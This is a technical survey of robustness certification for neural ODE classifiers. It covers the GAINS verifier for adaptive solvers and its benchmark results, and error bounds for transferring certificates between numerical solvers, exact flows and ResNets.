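The size of the graph depends on the range of step sizes. The largest possible step is $T$, the smallest is $h_{\min}$, and neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of $\alpha$, so there are about $\log(T/h_{\min})/\log\alpha$ of them. Since $\alpha$ is a whole number, every step size is a multiple of the smallest one, and all times lie on a common grid with at most $T/h_{\min}$ points. The number of nodes is therefore at most about

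$$v = \frac{T}{h_{\min}} \cdot \frac{\log(T/h_{\min})}{\log \alpha}.$$

For $T = 1$, $h_{\min} = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 2$, this is 282. Clipped last steps can land off the grid, but the limit of two rejections after clipping keeps the number of extra nodes small. For fixed $h_{\min}$ and $\alpha$, $v$ grows like $T\log T$. Each edge of the graph represents a solver step, and a graph with $v$ nodes has at most $v(v-1)/2$ edges, so the paper's bound on the number of solver steps is of order $T^2 \log^2 T$.

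The quadratic bound is loose if the verifier uses only boxes. No node has more than three outgoing edges, so the number of edges also grows only like $T \log T$. The quadratic bound is more realistic if the verifier computes linear bounds at every node, since each node then needs its own pass back through the graph.

The paper defines a node by time and step size only. A solver that has hit its minimum step size switches off its error control and accepts every remaining step, while a solver in normal operation at the same node may double its step. A verifier must account for both, but the paper does not explain how the graph handles a solver without error control.

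### Merging linear bounds

Boxes lose precision quickly over many steps, so GAINS also computes bounds that are linear in the starting state. It uses DeepPoly, which bounds ordinary networks by substituting linear bounds backwards from the output, layer by layer. In the trajectory graph, the verifier substitutes backwards from $(T, 0)$ along every incoming edge.

When a node has several outgoing edges, the verifier gets several linear bounds on the same output, one for each branch. Keeping them all would bring back the exponential growth, so it replaces them with a single linear bound that is valid for every branch. For two upper bounds $u_1$ and $u_2$, that bound must lie above their maximum, which one can write with a ReLU:

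$$\max(u_1, u_2) = u_1 + \text{ReLU}(u_2 - u_1).$$

DeepPoly already has a linear upper bound for a ReLU. For example, let $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = x + 0.5$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The ReLU's input is $u_2 - u_1 = x - 0.5$, which ranges from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, and the linear upper bound on its output is $0.5x$. Adding $u_1$ gives the merged bound, $1 + 0.5x$. This equals the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ at both ends of the interval, but at $x = 0.5$ the bound is 1.25 and the maximum is 1. With more than two branches, the verifier repeats the procedure. Lower bounds work the same way.

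A linear program could find the tightest merged bound, but in $d$ dimensions it would need a constraint for each of the $2^d$ corners of the input box. Zeqiri and colleagues compared the ReLU method with a linear program that samples the corners. The linear program gave tighter bounds up to 75 dimensions but took around 100,000 times as long. It is impractical because certifying one image involves several hundred merges in up to 512 dimensions.

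GAINS computes both interval and linear bounds and keeps the tighter one for each neuron. On FMNIST, this combination certified more images than either kind of bound alone, and linear bounds did better than intervals.

### Results on images

The classifiers have two convolutional layers, an ODE block with $T = 1$, average pooling and a linear output layer. The vector field has two convolutional layers with ReLUs. The ODE's state has 32 channels of $4 \times 4$ values, or 512 variables, and the whole model has 45,866 parameters. The tolerance of 0.005 applies to the sum of the errors over all 512 variables, so it is quite strict.

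Certified training uses interval bounds to approximate the worst-case loss. Building the full graph for every training image would take too long, so the training procedure samples up to eight paths through it. Sampling affects how well the model trains but not whether its certificates are valid, because the verifier builds the full graph after training.

The table gives accuracies on the first 1,000 test images, averaged over three runs. Each pair gives the accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack, then the certified accuracy. The number after "certified" or "adversarial" is the perturbation size used in training, and all sizes are fractions of the full brightness range.

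| Data and training | No attack | Size 0.1 | Size 0.15 | Size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8% | 23.2% / 0% | 2.5% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% |
| MNIST, adversarial 0.11 | 99.2% | 95.4% / 0% | 88.3% / 0% | 59.4% / 0% |
| MNIST, certified 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% / 89.0% | 84.0% / 47.2% | 21.4% / 0.2% |
| MNIST, certified 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% / 86.8% | 86.8% / 83.7% | 84.5% / 79.7% |
| FMNIST, standard | 88.6% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | – |
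| FMNIST, adversarial 0.11 | 80.9% | 70.2% / 0% | 47.1% / 0% | – |
| FMNIST, certified 0.11 | 75.1% | 65.7% / 62.5% | 21.1% / 13.3% | – |
| FMNIST, certified 0.16 | 71.5% | 64.0% / 61.2% | 60.1% / 55.0% | – |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two numbers in each pair. For the MNIST model with certified training at 0.11, it is between 89.0% and 91.5% at size 0.1, a tight range. For the adversarially trained model, it could be anywhere from 0% to 95.4%. That model may well be more robust, but GAINS cannot prove it robust on a single image. So in practice GAINS is a training method as well as a verifier, and a developer cannot expect it to certify an existing model that had ordinary training.

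Certified training reduces accuracy on clean images from about 99% to 95.5% on MNIST, and from 88.6% to 75.1% on FMNIST. TisODE, a neural ODE trained to resist attacks but without certificates, reached 99.3% on clean MNIST images and 55.5% under attack at size 0.2. The model with certified training at 0.22 was less accurate on clean images, at 91.8%, but more accurate under attack, at 84.5%.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 60.8% accuracy without an attack. But the perturbation size was only 0.001, and neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. No other 8-bit image lies within 0.001 of the original, so the certificate covers only changes such as rounding or later processing. The *FI-ODE* certificates of Huang and colleagues cover larger perturbations, with a Euclidean size of 0.141, which is enough to change every pixel value by 0.0025,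 but they apply to the exact flow rather than the solver.

### Results on patient records

GAINS also certifies forecasts on PhysioNet, a set of 8,000 records from intensive care units with up to 48 hours of irregular measurements of 35 quantities. The model predicts the last measurement from data at least 6, 12 or 24 hours older. An encoder turns this data into the starting state of a 20-variable ODE, which the controlled solver integrates to the forecast time. The encoder also contains a neural ODE, but it takes one Euler step between observations, so it has only one possible step sequence.

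A forecast counts as robust if perturbing the input cannot raise its mean absolute error above 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01. The inputs are mostly rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the table is for perturbations of size 0.1.

| Hours withheld | Training | Mean error | Robust under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Standard | 0.474 | 13.7% | 0% |
| | Certified 0.1 | 0.511 | 77.0% | 60.4% |
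| | Certified 0.2 | 0.576 | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| 12 | Standard | 0.499 | 16.6% | 0% |
| | Certified 0.1 | 0.509 | 74.3% | 55.8% |
| | Certified 0.2 | 0.529 | 87.8% | 80.3% |
| 24 | Standard | 0.512 | 23.6% | 0% |
| | Certified 0.1 | 0.515 | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| | Certified 0.2 | 0.537 | 92.3% | 89.4% |

Robustness reduces accuracy only slightly here, except when the model forecasts only six hours ahead. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that the bounds loosen more in that setting because the longer input requires more encoder steps. The definition of robustness also slightly favors less accurate models, since it permits a larger increase in error when the original error is larger.

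The 0% for standard training reflects a breakdown of the verifier and doesn't measure how many of these forecasts are robust. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, where the project took place, warns in the code's instructions that certification of these models "is expected to fail" because of overflow errors, which occur when the bounds become too large for the computer's number format.

### What the certificate covers

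The certificate holds for the controlled solver with one set of weights and solver settings. The average first step from training is one of these settings, so a developer has to store it with the weights. A program that loads the same weights into ordinary DOPRI5 has no certificate, even with the same tolerance, because DOPRI5 can take step sizes that the graph does not contain.

The certificate also does not bound the distance to the exact flow. On the field $1 - \cos(8\pi t)$, a controlled Euler–Heun solver with a first step of 1/4 fails just as an ordinary one does. The trajectory graph has a single path, and the verifier correctly proves that the solver's output equals its input, but the exact flow adds 1 to the input.

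Batching could cause a mismatch between the certificate and the running program. The paper defines the solver and the graph for a single input, but the implementation extends torchdiffeq, which uses the same steps for all inputs in a batch. The training rule for the first step includes a threshold that scales with the batch size, which suggests that at least some of the norms are computed over the whole batch. The paper does not specify whether test inputs share steps. If they do, the error estimates of other inputs add to $\delta$, and the solver may reject a step that it would accept for one input alone.

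A developer can avoid this by running inputs one at a time or giving each input its own steps. They could also certify the model for all batches at once by assuming that the solver might reject any step at any node. The minimum step size would keep the graph finite, but the graph would have to include the runs in which the solver switches off its error control, and the bounds would be looser.

The paper does not discuss rounding, and its proofs treat the solver's arithmetic as exact. Near a threshold, a rounding error in $\delta$ can change the solver's decision. If the computed bounds on $\delta$ end just below 1, the graph has no edge for a rejection, but the deployed program might still reject the step because of rounding.

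### Freezing the step sequence

A simpler way to get a certifiable solver with uneven steps is to run the adaptive solver on typical inputs, choose one step sequence, and use it for every input. The steps differ in size but are the same for every input, so a verifier can unroll the solver like any other fixed-step solver.

This removes the branches and jumps, makes the output independent of the batch, and fixes the number of steps. For a ReLU vector field, the solver map is piecewise linear again, but it can be a large network. DOPRI5 needs six new evaluations of $f$ per step, so five steps with the vector field from the image experiments contain about 30,000 ReLUs. That is too many for exact encodings, but linear bounds can handle a network this large.

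The sequence of steps must be the same for all inputs. Freezing a separate sequence for each clean test image would not work, because the deployed program receives only the perturbed image and cannot determine which steps the solver would have taken on the clean one.

Freezing the step size removes error control. In the decay example, a frozen step of 0.1 returns $0.905x$ for every start $x$, with no jump at 1. For a start at 3, the error estimate is 0.015, three times the tolerance, and the solver continues anyway. The actual error is only 0.0005, but on a less regular vector field an unusual input could produce a large error. The program can still compute the error estimate and raise an alarm when it exceeds the tolerance. A verifier can then prove that no allowed input triggers the alarm by bounding the estimate over those inputs.

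Some GAINS results suggest that freezing the step sequence would lose little. On FMNIST, training along only the solver's path for the unperturbed image gave a certified accuracy of 60.7% for perturbations of size 0.1, compared with 61.2% for training along several sampled paths. The torchode measurements, in which learned equations needed similar step sizes for all inputs, also suggest this. However, Zeqiri and colleagues do not compare GAINS with a frozen sequence or any other fixed-step solver, so it is unclear whether their classifiers benefit from adaptive steps. A developer who can choose the solver should probably try a frozen sequence first and use GAINS if different inputs need different steps.

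### What ordinary DOPRI5 would need

For unmodified DOPRI5, a verifier would have to track sets of triples $(x, t, h)$, since the time and the step size vary with the input. The step-size rule is relatively easy to handle. The factor $0.9\,\delta^{-1/5}$ decreases as $\delta$ grows, so its values at the ends of a range of $\delta$ bound it over the whole range, and the usual cap of 10 keeps it finite when $\delta$ is close to zero. Because of the fifth root, bounding $\delta$ only to within a factor of 2 still determines the next step size to within 15%.

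Merging is harder with continuous step sizes, because two sequences almost never reach exactly the same time and step size. The verifier would have to divide the possible pairs of time and step size into small cells and merge all sequences that land in the same cell. Cells 0.001 wide, for times from 0 to 1 and step sizes from 0.02 to 1, give 980,000 nodes, compared with 282 for the controlled solver. Each merge also discards the exact time within the cell, and these losses add up over the steps.

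This might still work for very small perturbations, since $\delta$ then varies little and the solver reaches only a few cells. The first step would need a fixed value or its own bounds. For perturbations as large as those in the MNIST experiments, changing the solver is much easier than certifying the original.

### Work since GAINS

As of October 2026, no later method appears to supersede GAINS for adaptive solvers. Most recent work on robust neural ODEs is about training. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) adds a penalty to the training loss that encourages solutions to move closer together, and tests the resulting classifiers on MNIST and FMNIST images with noise and attacks. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) aims to make discretized neural ODEs robust, which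 is closer to the deployed computation, but its evidence is also experimental. Neither method certifies an adaptive solver, though a model that contracts might be easier to certify with GAINS.

Recent verifiers mostly analyze the exact flow. Sayed and colleagues describe their 2026 mixed-monotonicity method as particularly suited to high-dimensional and real-time systems, but they demonstrate it only on systems with at most five state variables.

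### The case for certifying the solver

For a classifier, the solver map is the function that the developers trained, tested and deployed. Without a true differential equation behind the labels, the exact flow is not a better standard than the solver map, and a proof about it has little value to the model's users.

Zeqiri and colleagues add that the solver significantly affects practical robustness. Their attacks on the step sequence only partly support this, because a different step sequence often leads to nearly the same output, particularly with a strict tolerance. The argument is strongest for coarse solvers and for inputs near a decision boundary, where a small numerical error can change the label.

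Certifying the solver has also worked on larger nonlinear models. GAINS handled 512 state variables, while the largest nonlinear system in the NNVODE comparison had 12. A solver verifier has no remainder terms to bound, and it can use existing fast methods for ordinary networks. Much of the difference probably comes from training, though. GAINS certified none of the test images for models with standard or adversarial training, and the systems in the NNVODE comparison had no certified training.

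The main objection to such a certificate is that it is tied to the solver's settings. When software has controlled releases, the developer can manage this by treating the solver and its settings as part of the model and recertifying whenever they change. The problem is more serious if users choose their own tolerance, or if a library update can change the solver without the developer noticing.

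## Carrying a certificate from one object to the other

Suppose someone has proved that a solver's output is within a distance $E$ of the exact flow's output for every allowed input. A certificate for the flow then also covers the solver if the flow satisfies the certified property with a margin larger than $E$. The same reasoning works from the solver to the flow. The hard part is proving a bound $E$ small enough to be useful.

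### The classical bound

Kværnø's recursion for the error of Euler's method also holds in several dimensions, where the local error has the integral form

$$d_{n+1} = \int_0^h (h-s)\,x''(t_n+s)\,ds,$$

so its norm is at most $h^2M/2$ if $M$ bounds $\|x''\|$ along the exact solution. The error starts at zero, and applying the recursion $N = T/h$ times gives

$$\|e_N\| \le \frac{h^2M}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1+hL)^k = \frac{hM}{2}\cdot\frac{(1+hL)^N-1}{L} \le \frac{hM}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{LT}-1}{L}.$$

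The last inequality holds because $1 + hL \le e^{hL}$.

If the vector field does not depend on time, then $x'' = f'(x)f(x)$, so any bound $B$ on the speed $\|f\|$ gives a valid $M = LB$.

For a network with a bounded activation such as tanh, $L$ and $B$ follow from the sizes of the weights. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* derives such a bound for $f(x) = \widetilde W\sigma(Wx+b)+\tilde b$ and multiplies it by the Lipschitz constant of the output layer, as a certificate about class scores requires. But the formula printed in March 2026 mistakenly includes an extra division by the norm of $W$. For $f(x) = 1 + \tanh(10x)$ and one Euler step of 0.01 from $x = 0$, the true error is 0.00052, while the printed formula gives a bound of only 0.00011. Removing the extra division gives 0.00105, which is a valid bound.

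A proof that the error goes to zero is not enough for a certificate if the constant in the error bound is unknown. In *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights*, Avelin and Nyström (2019) prove that the expected training results of a ResNet and its neural ODE differ by at most a constant divided by the number of layers. They give no value for the constant, so their theorem cannot be used to calculate how many layers are enough.

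### Letting the flow carry the errors

The factor $e^{LT}$ is often far too large. The constant $L$ measures every kind of variation in $f$, including rotation, which does not move states apart. A one-sided Lipschitz constant measures only how fast two states separate. It is a number $\mu$ with

$$\langle f(x)-f(z),\,x-z\rangle \le \mu\,\|x-z\|^2$$

for all $x$ and $z$ in the region of interest. This is the contraction condition with $\mu$ in place of minus the contraction rate, so two exact solutions move apart by at most a factor of $e^{\mu t}$ in time $t$. The smallest valid $\mu$ is never larger than $L$. According to *Guaranteed optimal reachability control of reaction-diffusion equations using one-sided Lipschitz constants* (2019), Dahlquist and Lozinskii introduced the idea independently, in order to bound errors in initial value problems.

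An Euler step can stretch distances by more than $e^{\mu h}$, so $\mu$ cannot simply replace $L$ in the recursion. The proof has to let the exact flow carry each local error to the final time:

1. Let the solver visit the states $x_0, \dots, x_N$ at times $t_0, \dots, t_N$, with steps $h_n = t_{n+1} - t_n$.
2. From each $x_n$, follow the exact solution to time $T$ and call its endpoint $p_n$. Then $p_0$ is the flow's output and $p_N$ is the solver's output.
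3. The solutions that end at $p_n$ and $p_{n+1}$ differ at time $t_{n+1}$ by one local error, of size at most $h_n^2M/2$. The flow then stretches this difference by at most $e^{\mu(T-t_{n+1})}$.
4. Add up the distances between neighbouring endpoints.

With $h$ for the longest step and $\mu > 0$, the result is

$$\|p_N - p_0\| \le \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e^{\mu(T-t_{n+1})}\,\frac{h_n^2M}{2} \le \frac{hM}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\mu T}-1}{\mu}.$$

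To get the second inequality, we replace one factor $h_n$ by $h$ and compare the remaining sum with the integral of $e^{\mu(T-s)}$. For $\mu = 0$ the last fraction becomes $T$. For negative $\mu$ the final bound needs an extra factor $e^{|\mu|h}$, which is close to 1 when the steps are short.

The classical bound can be thousands of times larger than the bound with $\mu$. The planar field from the earlier example contracts at rate 1 while turning at 10 radians per unit of time. With a starting state of norm 1, $T = 1$ and $h = 0.001$, the constants are $L \approx 10.05$, $\mu = -1$ and $M = 101$. The classical bound is then 116 and the bound with $\mu$ is 0.032, while the true error is 0.019.

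### Steps that depend on the input

The derivation with $\mu$ holds for every sequence of steps no larger than $h$, equal or not, including sequences the solver chooses from the input. Rejected steps don't matter, because the solver discards their results. Jumps in the solver map are not a problem either, because no jump can be larger than $2E$ if every output is within $E$ of a continuous flow.

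This argument applies to an adaptive solver only if the solver enforces a maximum step size. The error tolerance does not guarantee a maximum, because the solver compares it with an error estimate that can be wrong.

For a method of order $p$ whose local error is at most $Ch^{p+1}$, the same sum gives $Ch^p(e^{\mu T}-1)/\mu$. On $dx/dt = -x$, for example, a Heun step has a local error of at most $h^3|x|/6$. Any Heun solver with steps up to 0.1, started between $-1$ and 1, therefore ends within 0.0012 of the flow at $T = 1$, however its step sizes are chosen.

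Finding $C$ for a neural network is harder. For a method of order 5, such as the one DOPRI5 uses to advance the solution, the standard formulas for $C$ involve derivatives of $f$ up to the fifth. These derivatives can be very large for a tanh network, and they do not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network.

### Where the bounds on the vector field have to hold

A verifier can compute $L$, $\mu$, $B$ and $M$ over the whole space or over a limited region $D$. The limited region usually gives smaller constants, but it may have to be larger than an enclosure of the exact solutions. In the classical proof, $M$ has to hold along the exact solutions, and $L$ has to hold between the exact state and the solver's state at each time step. The proof with $\mu$ also follows exact solutions that start from the solver's states. $M$ has to hold along each of these solutions for one step, and $\mu$ between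 neighbouring ones up to time $T$.

*Constructing invariant tori using guaranteed Euler method* assumes that a region containing the solutions is given. For a trained network, the verifier has to prove that the region is large enough. It can widen an enclosure of the exact solutions by some distance $r$, take a convex region $D$ around the result, and compute the classical bound with the constants for $D$. If the bound is below $r$, the solver never leaves $D$. This follows by induction, because the solver starts inside $D$ and the bound keeps each next state within $r$ of the exact solution. For example, if $r$ is 0.1, a bound of 0.03 completes the proof. If the bound is 0.2, the verifier has to try a larger $r$, which may also increase the constants.

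For a differentiable field on a convex $D$, $\mu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, $(f' + f'^\top)/2$, over all states in $D$. The largest value among sampled states is not enough, because states between the samples may have a larger one.

The activation function can make $\mu$ much larger than the weights suggest. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

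on its own contracts at rate 1. For $f(x) = \tanh(Ax)$, the Jacobian multiplies each row of $A$ by the slope of tanh at that unit. Where the slopes are 1 and 0.1, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is about 3.97, so nearby states can move apart quickly. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) treats the search for the worst combination of slopes as an eigenvalue optimization problem.

Standard training generally does not keep $\mu$ moderate, according to *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*. An example in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) has a one-sided constant of about 4.65, so its flow stretches distances by at most a factor of about 104.6 over one unit of time.

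Letting $\mu$ vary with time can give a much tighter error bound than using its worst-case value. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) replaces $\mu T$ with the integral of $\mu(t)$. If $\mu$ is 3 during the first half of a unit interval and $-3$ during the second half, the worst-case bound allows errors to grow by a factor of about 20. The integral shows that no error is larger at the end of the interval than when the solver made it.

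### The solver as a perturbed flow

There is another way to see the solver's output, as the exact solution of a slightly different equation. Join the Euler states by straight lines and call the resulting path $y(t)$. During the step from $x_n$, the path moves at the constant rate $f(x_n)$, so

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f(y) + d(t), \qquad d(t) = f(x_n) - f(y(t)).$$

The path stays within $hB$ of the start of its current step, so $\|d(t)\| \le LhB$. If $f$ also depends on time, the bound also includes $h$ times the largest rate at which $f$ changes with time.

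A certificate that holds for every disturbance of this size therefore covers the exact flow ($d = 0$) and the Euler solver, including an adaptive Euler solver with steps up to $h$. A validated integrator can produce such a certificate by adding a ball of radius $LhB$ to the vector field at every step. Its enclosure then also contains the straight lines between the solver's states, so it would detect the cart that crosses an unsafe zone between two grid times.

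The perturbation view also simplifies invariance certificates. Let the safe set be $\{V \le c\}$, with $\nabla V\cdot f \le -\eta$ and $\|\nabla V\| \le G$ on its boundary. Along the path $y$, $V$ changes at a rate of at most $-\eta + G\,LhB$ at the boundary. If $h < \eta/(GLB)$, this rate is negative, so $y$ cannot leave the set. This argument needs the margin only on the boundary, whereas the earlier argument for Euler's method needed a thin layer inside it.

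For the field $(1-\|x\|)x$ and the disc of radius 1.05, the field points inwards at speed 0.0525 on the boundary. Inside the disc, $L = 1.1$ and $B = 0.25$. An Euler solver with any mix of step sizes up to 0.19 therefore stays in the disc forever. The true limit for equal steps is about 1.56, roughly 8 times as large, but this proof requires no analysis of the solver map.

To bound the distance from the flow, let $e = y - x$ be the difference between the Euler path and the exact solution. By the definition of $\mu$, its norm grows at a rate of at most $\mu\|e\| + \|d\|$. Solving this inequality gives

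$$\|e(T)\| \le \int_0^T e^{\mu(T-s)}\|d(s)\|\,ds \le LhB\cdot\frac{e^{\mu T}-1}{\mu}.$$

This bound is up to twice as large as the bound with local errors, because it treats the disturbance as if it had its maximum size throughout each step. But $L$ and $B$ have to hold only along the Euler path, and $\mu$ only between this path and the exact solution. The proof doesn't use solutions restarted from the solver's states. It also doesn't need a derivative of $f$, so it works for ReLU networks.

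Le Coënt, De Vuyst and colleagues apply this argument to control systems that switch between several vector fields in *Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method* (2017). They run Euler's method from the centre of a ball of starting states and compute a radius around its path within which every exact solution from the ball stays. Several such balls can cover the whole input set, but the number needed grows quickly with the dimension. Le Coënt and Fribourg use the same kind of estimate in *Guaranteed Control of Sampled Switched Systems using Semi-Lagrangian Schemes* (2019) to prove that exact trajectories stay in a safe set when nearby Euler trajectories do.

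The method in the 2017 paper has two weaknesses. First, one inequality in the proof makes the radius larger than necessary. With $\mu = -1$ and no solver error, the radius shrinks to 61% of its initial value after one unit of time, while the inequality for $\|e\|$ above gives 37%. Second, Le Coënt and colleagues compute $L$ and $\mu$ with a local optimizer in Octave, which can stop at a local maximum and return a constant that is too small. The radius is then no longer guaranteed. Interval bounds on the Jacobian would avoid this problem.

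### Residual bounds for one input

The same inequality works for any solver if one draws a smooth curve $\hat x(t)$ through its states. The curve's residual is $\hat x'(t) - f(\hat x(t), t)$, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation. If $\delta(t)$ bounds the norm of the residual, then

$$\|\hat x(T) - x(T)\| \le e^{\mu T}\,\|\hat x(0)-u\| + \int_0^T e^{\mu(T-s)}\,\delta(s)\,ds.$$

One RK4 step of size 1 on $dx/dt = -x$, starting at $x = 1$, returns 0.375. The cubic curve that matches the values and slopes at both ends is $1 - s + s^2/2 - s^3/8$. Its residual is $s^2(1-s)/8$, and with $\mu = -1$ the integral bound is 0.0071. This equals the true error of the step because the equation is linear and one-dimensional and the residual never changes sign. In general the bound is looser, but the derivation needs no high-order derivatives of $f$.

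Most recent work on such bounds concerns physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which take a time as input and output an approximate state directly. The argument does not depend on how the curve was produced, so it also applies to a solver. Huseynov and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds of this type for single trajectories. A lower bound above zero would prove that the solver and the flow disagree. But their general lower bound becomes trivial when the approximation starts at exactly the right state, as a solver does. For linear systems, they avoid this by using the sign of the residual as well as its size.

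The residual has to be small at every time, not just at the times where it is measured. On the field $1 - \cos(8\pi t)$ with Euler steps of 1/4, the solver's path is constant. Its residual is zero at every grid time but reaches 2 in size between them, and the integral of its size is 1, which is the true error. Sampling the residual only at the grid times would give an error bound of zero.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) closes this gap by adding a term for how much the residual can change between samples. A second option is to bound the residual with an SMT solver, a program that proves statements about formulas. Even then, a Lipschitz constant of 2 over 5 units of time gives a stretching factor of $e^{10}$, which according to the paper makes the final bound "practically useless".

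*Casimir-electrostatic pull-in in nanoelectromechanical actuators* (2026) models a tiny electrically driven device and applies a residual bound to its trained network, but the bound overflows over the full time window. Where the bound gives a number, the calculation uses the root mean square of the residual at sampled points instead of its maximum, and the paper acknowledges that the result is a certificate only under that substitution. It concludes that a useful bound over the whole window needs a one-sided constant, which it calls a "logarithmic norm", or a validated integrator.

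For partial differential equations, *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) likewise notes that a small residual does not by itself guarantee a small error, and combines residual bounds with stability estimates for each equation. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) estimates how much discretizing a neural ODE changes the training objective, and uses the estimate to decide where to add layers. Its error formula contains a term cubic in the unknown error, so turning the estimate into a proof would require bounding that term.

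A residual bound for one input does not cover nearby inputs, so a robustness certificate needs either a residual bound that holds for every perturbed input or a proof that solutions from nearby inputs stay close. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published bound of this kind for a large trained classifier with a multi-stage or adaptive solver.

### Transferring a proof between a neural ODE and a ResNet

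The most direct published transfer method is in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, where Sayed and colleagues compare the exact flow at time 1 with a single Euler step of size 1, which is a residual block. They write the difference for input $u$ as

$$\varepsilon(u) = \Phi_1(u) - \big(u + f(u)\big) = \tfrac12 f'(x(t^*))\,f(x(t^*))$$

for some unknown time $t^*$ between 0 and 1. To bound it for all inputs, they first compute a tube, an enclosure of every state that the flow can visit between times 0 and 1. They then bound $\tfrac12 f'(x)f(x)$ over the tube, which gives an error set $\Omega_\varepsilon$.

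Two algorithms use this set. The first verifies the neural ODE by enclosing the ResNet's outputs, adding every error in $\Omega_\varepsilon$, and checking whether the enlarged set is safe. The second verifies the ResNet by enclosing the flow's outputs and adding the negatives of the errors. Adding two sets here means taking every sum of an element of one and an element of the other. Subtracting the error set from the output set would shrink the output set and could lead to a false proof.

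Sayed and colleagues test both algorithms on a five-dimensional system that settles at a fixed point, $dx/dt = \tau x + W\tanh(x)$ with $\tau = -10^{-6}$. The property to prove is that the first coordinate ends between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second between 0.3 and 0.85. The tool CORA encloses the tube in pieces, bounds the error on each piece, and puts a box around the results. No coordinate of this box exceeds 0.064 in size, and both algorithms prove the property. The error set is necessary because some simulated outputs of the neural ODE lie outside the ResNet's enclosure.

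For comparison, they adapt the bound from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, which is the classical Euler bound with $T = 1$. With $L = 3.62$, the factor $(e^L-1)/L$ is about 10, and the error bound becomes 0.64. A bound this large cannot prove the property, because the safe range of the first coordinate is only 0.4 wide.

The comparison makes the older bound look worse than it is. The bound includes a factor of 10 for errors that later steps amplify, but the comparison covers only one step. With one step and no starting error, the recursion in the older paper's proof gives 0.064, half the bound on the second derivative. The real advantage of the new method is that it computes a set with a different range for each coordinate. Sayed and colleagues report that their set has about 16 million times less volume than the older bound. The unnecessary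 factor of 10 accounts for a factor of about 100,000 in five dimensions, and the shape of the set accounts for the remaining factor of about 160.

### The missing intermediate time

The formula for $\varepsilon(u)$ assumes that a single time $t^*$ works for every component of the vector. In several dimensions such a time may not exist, as with the remainder in a validated step.

The rotating field $f(x_1,x_2) = (-x_2,x_1)$ is a counterexample. From $(1,0)$, the flow reaches $(\cos 1,\sin 1)$ and the Euler step reaches $(1,1)$, so the true error is $(-0.460,-0.159)$, with norm 0.486. But $\tfrac12 f'(x)f(x) = -x/2$ has norm 0.5 everywhere on the solution, so no choice of $t^*$ gives the true error.

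The method survives if the error set is convex. The exact remainder is

$$\varepsilon(u) = \int_0^1 2(1-s)\cdot\tfrac12 f'(x(s))\,f(x(s))\,ds.$$

The weights $2(1-s)$ are non-negative and integrate to 1, so the true error $\varepsilon(u)$ is a weighted average of values of $\tfrac12 f'f$ along the solution. It therefore lies in any closed convex set that contains those values. The box in the experiment is convex, so the published result holds. However, the theorem in the paper allows any enclosure, and for the rotating field a thin curved set around the values of $-x/2$ would satisfy its conditions without containing the error. The theorem must also require $\Omega_\varepsilon$ to be convex.

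### What the transfer saves

Both algorithms begin with a tube that encloses the exact flow at all times up to 1. This limits the saving when the flow is the target, because the user could check the tube's final set directly. The first algorithm helps only if the tube is too coarse to prove the property but good enough to bound the error.

To certify the ResNet, a user can also verify a single residual block directly instead of transferring a certificate from the flow, and the block is usually easier to enclose than a flow. The second algorithm makes sense if a flow certificate already exists or if the user has no tool for the ResNet.

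Transfer is more useful when one flow certificate has to cover many solvers. The global bounds above allow this because one set of constants holds for every Euler step sequence below the maximum step. A certificate for one solver can also transfer to another through the flow if its margin exceeds the sum of the two solvers' errors.

The tube can also take little computation to find. If the speed of the flow never exceeds $B$, every state stays within $BT$ of the input set, so no reachability tool is needed. Such a tube is often very wide, though, which makes the constants over it large.

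### A margin budget

Suppose a verifier proves that, under the exact flow, the right class scores at least 0.3 higher than every other class for all allowed perturbations of an image. The classifier runs Euler's method with $h = 0.01$ up to $T = 1$, and the vector field has speed at most $B = 1$. Suppose also that a change in the final state changes the difference between any two scores by at most three times its size. The certificate then also covers the solver if the solver's final state is always less than 0.1 away from the flow's.

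With $M = LB$, the classical bound on the state error is $(hB/2)(e^{LT}-1)$. The table multiplies this bound by 3 to get an error in the scores, then subtracts that error from 0.3. The last two columns do the same with the one-sided bound for $\mu = 0.5$.

| $L$ | Score error from $L$ | Margin left | Score error from $\mu = 0.5$ | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.274 | 0.019 | 0.281 |
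| 2 | 0.096 | 0.204 | 0.039 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.804 | none | 0.078 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 2.21 | none | 0.097 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 330 | none | 0.195 | 0.105 |

The classical budget fails between $L = 3$ and $L = 4$. Since the exponent is $LT$, a longer time $T$ has the same effect as a steeper field. Smaller steps reduce the error bound only in proportion to the step size, so the solver would need 268 steps at $L = 4$ and about 110,000 at $L = 10$. Taking more steps also changes the solver map, which can reduce accuracy if the model learned to depend on its training solver.

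The one-sided error budget stays within the margin in every row because its error grows only in proportion to $L$. But it too exceeds the margin if the flow itself expands quickly. With $L = 5$ and the one-sided constant of 4.65 from the example above, the score error is 1.67, more than five times the margin.

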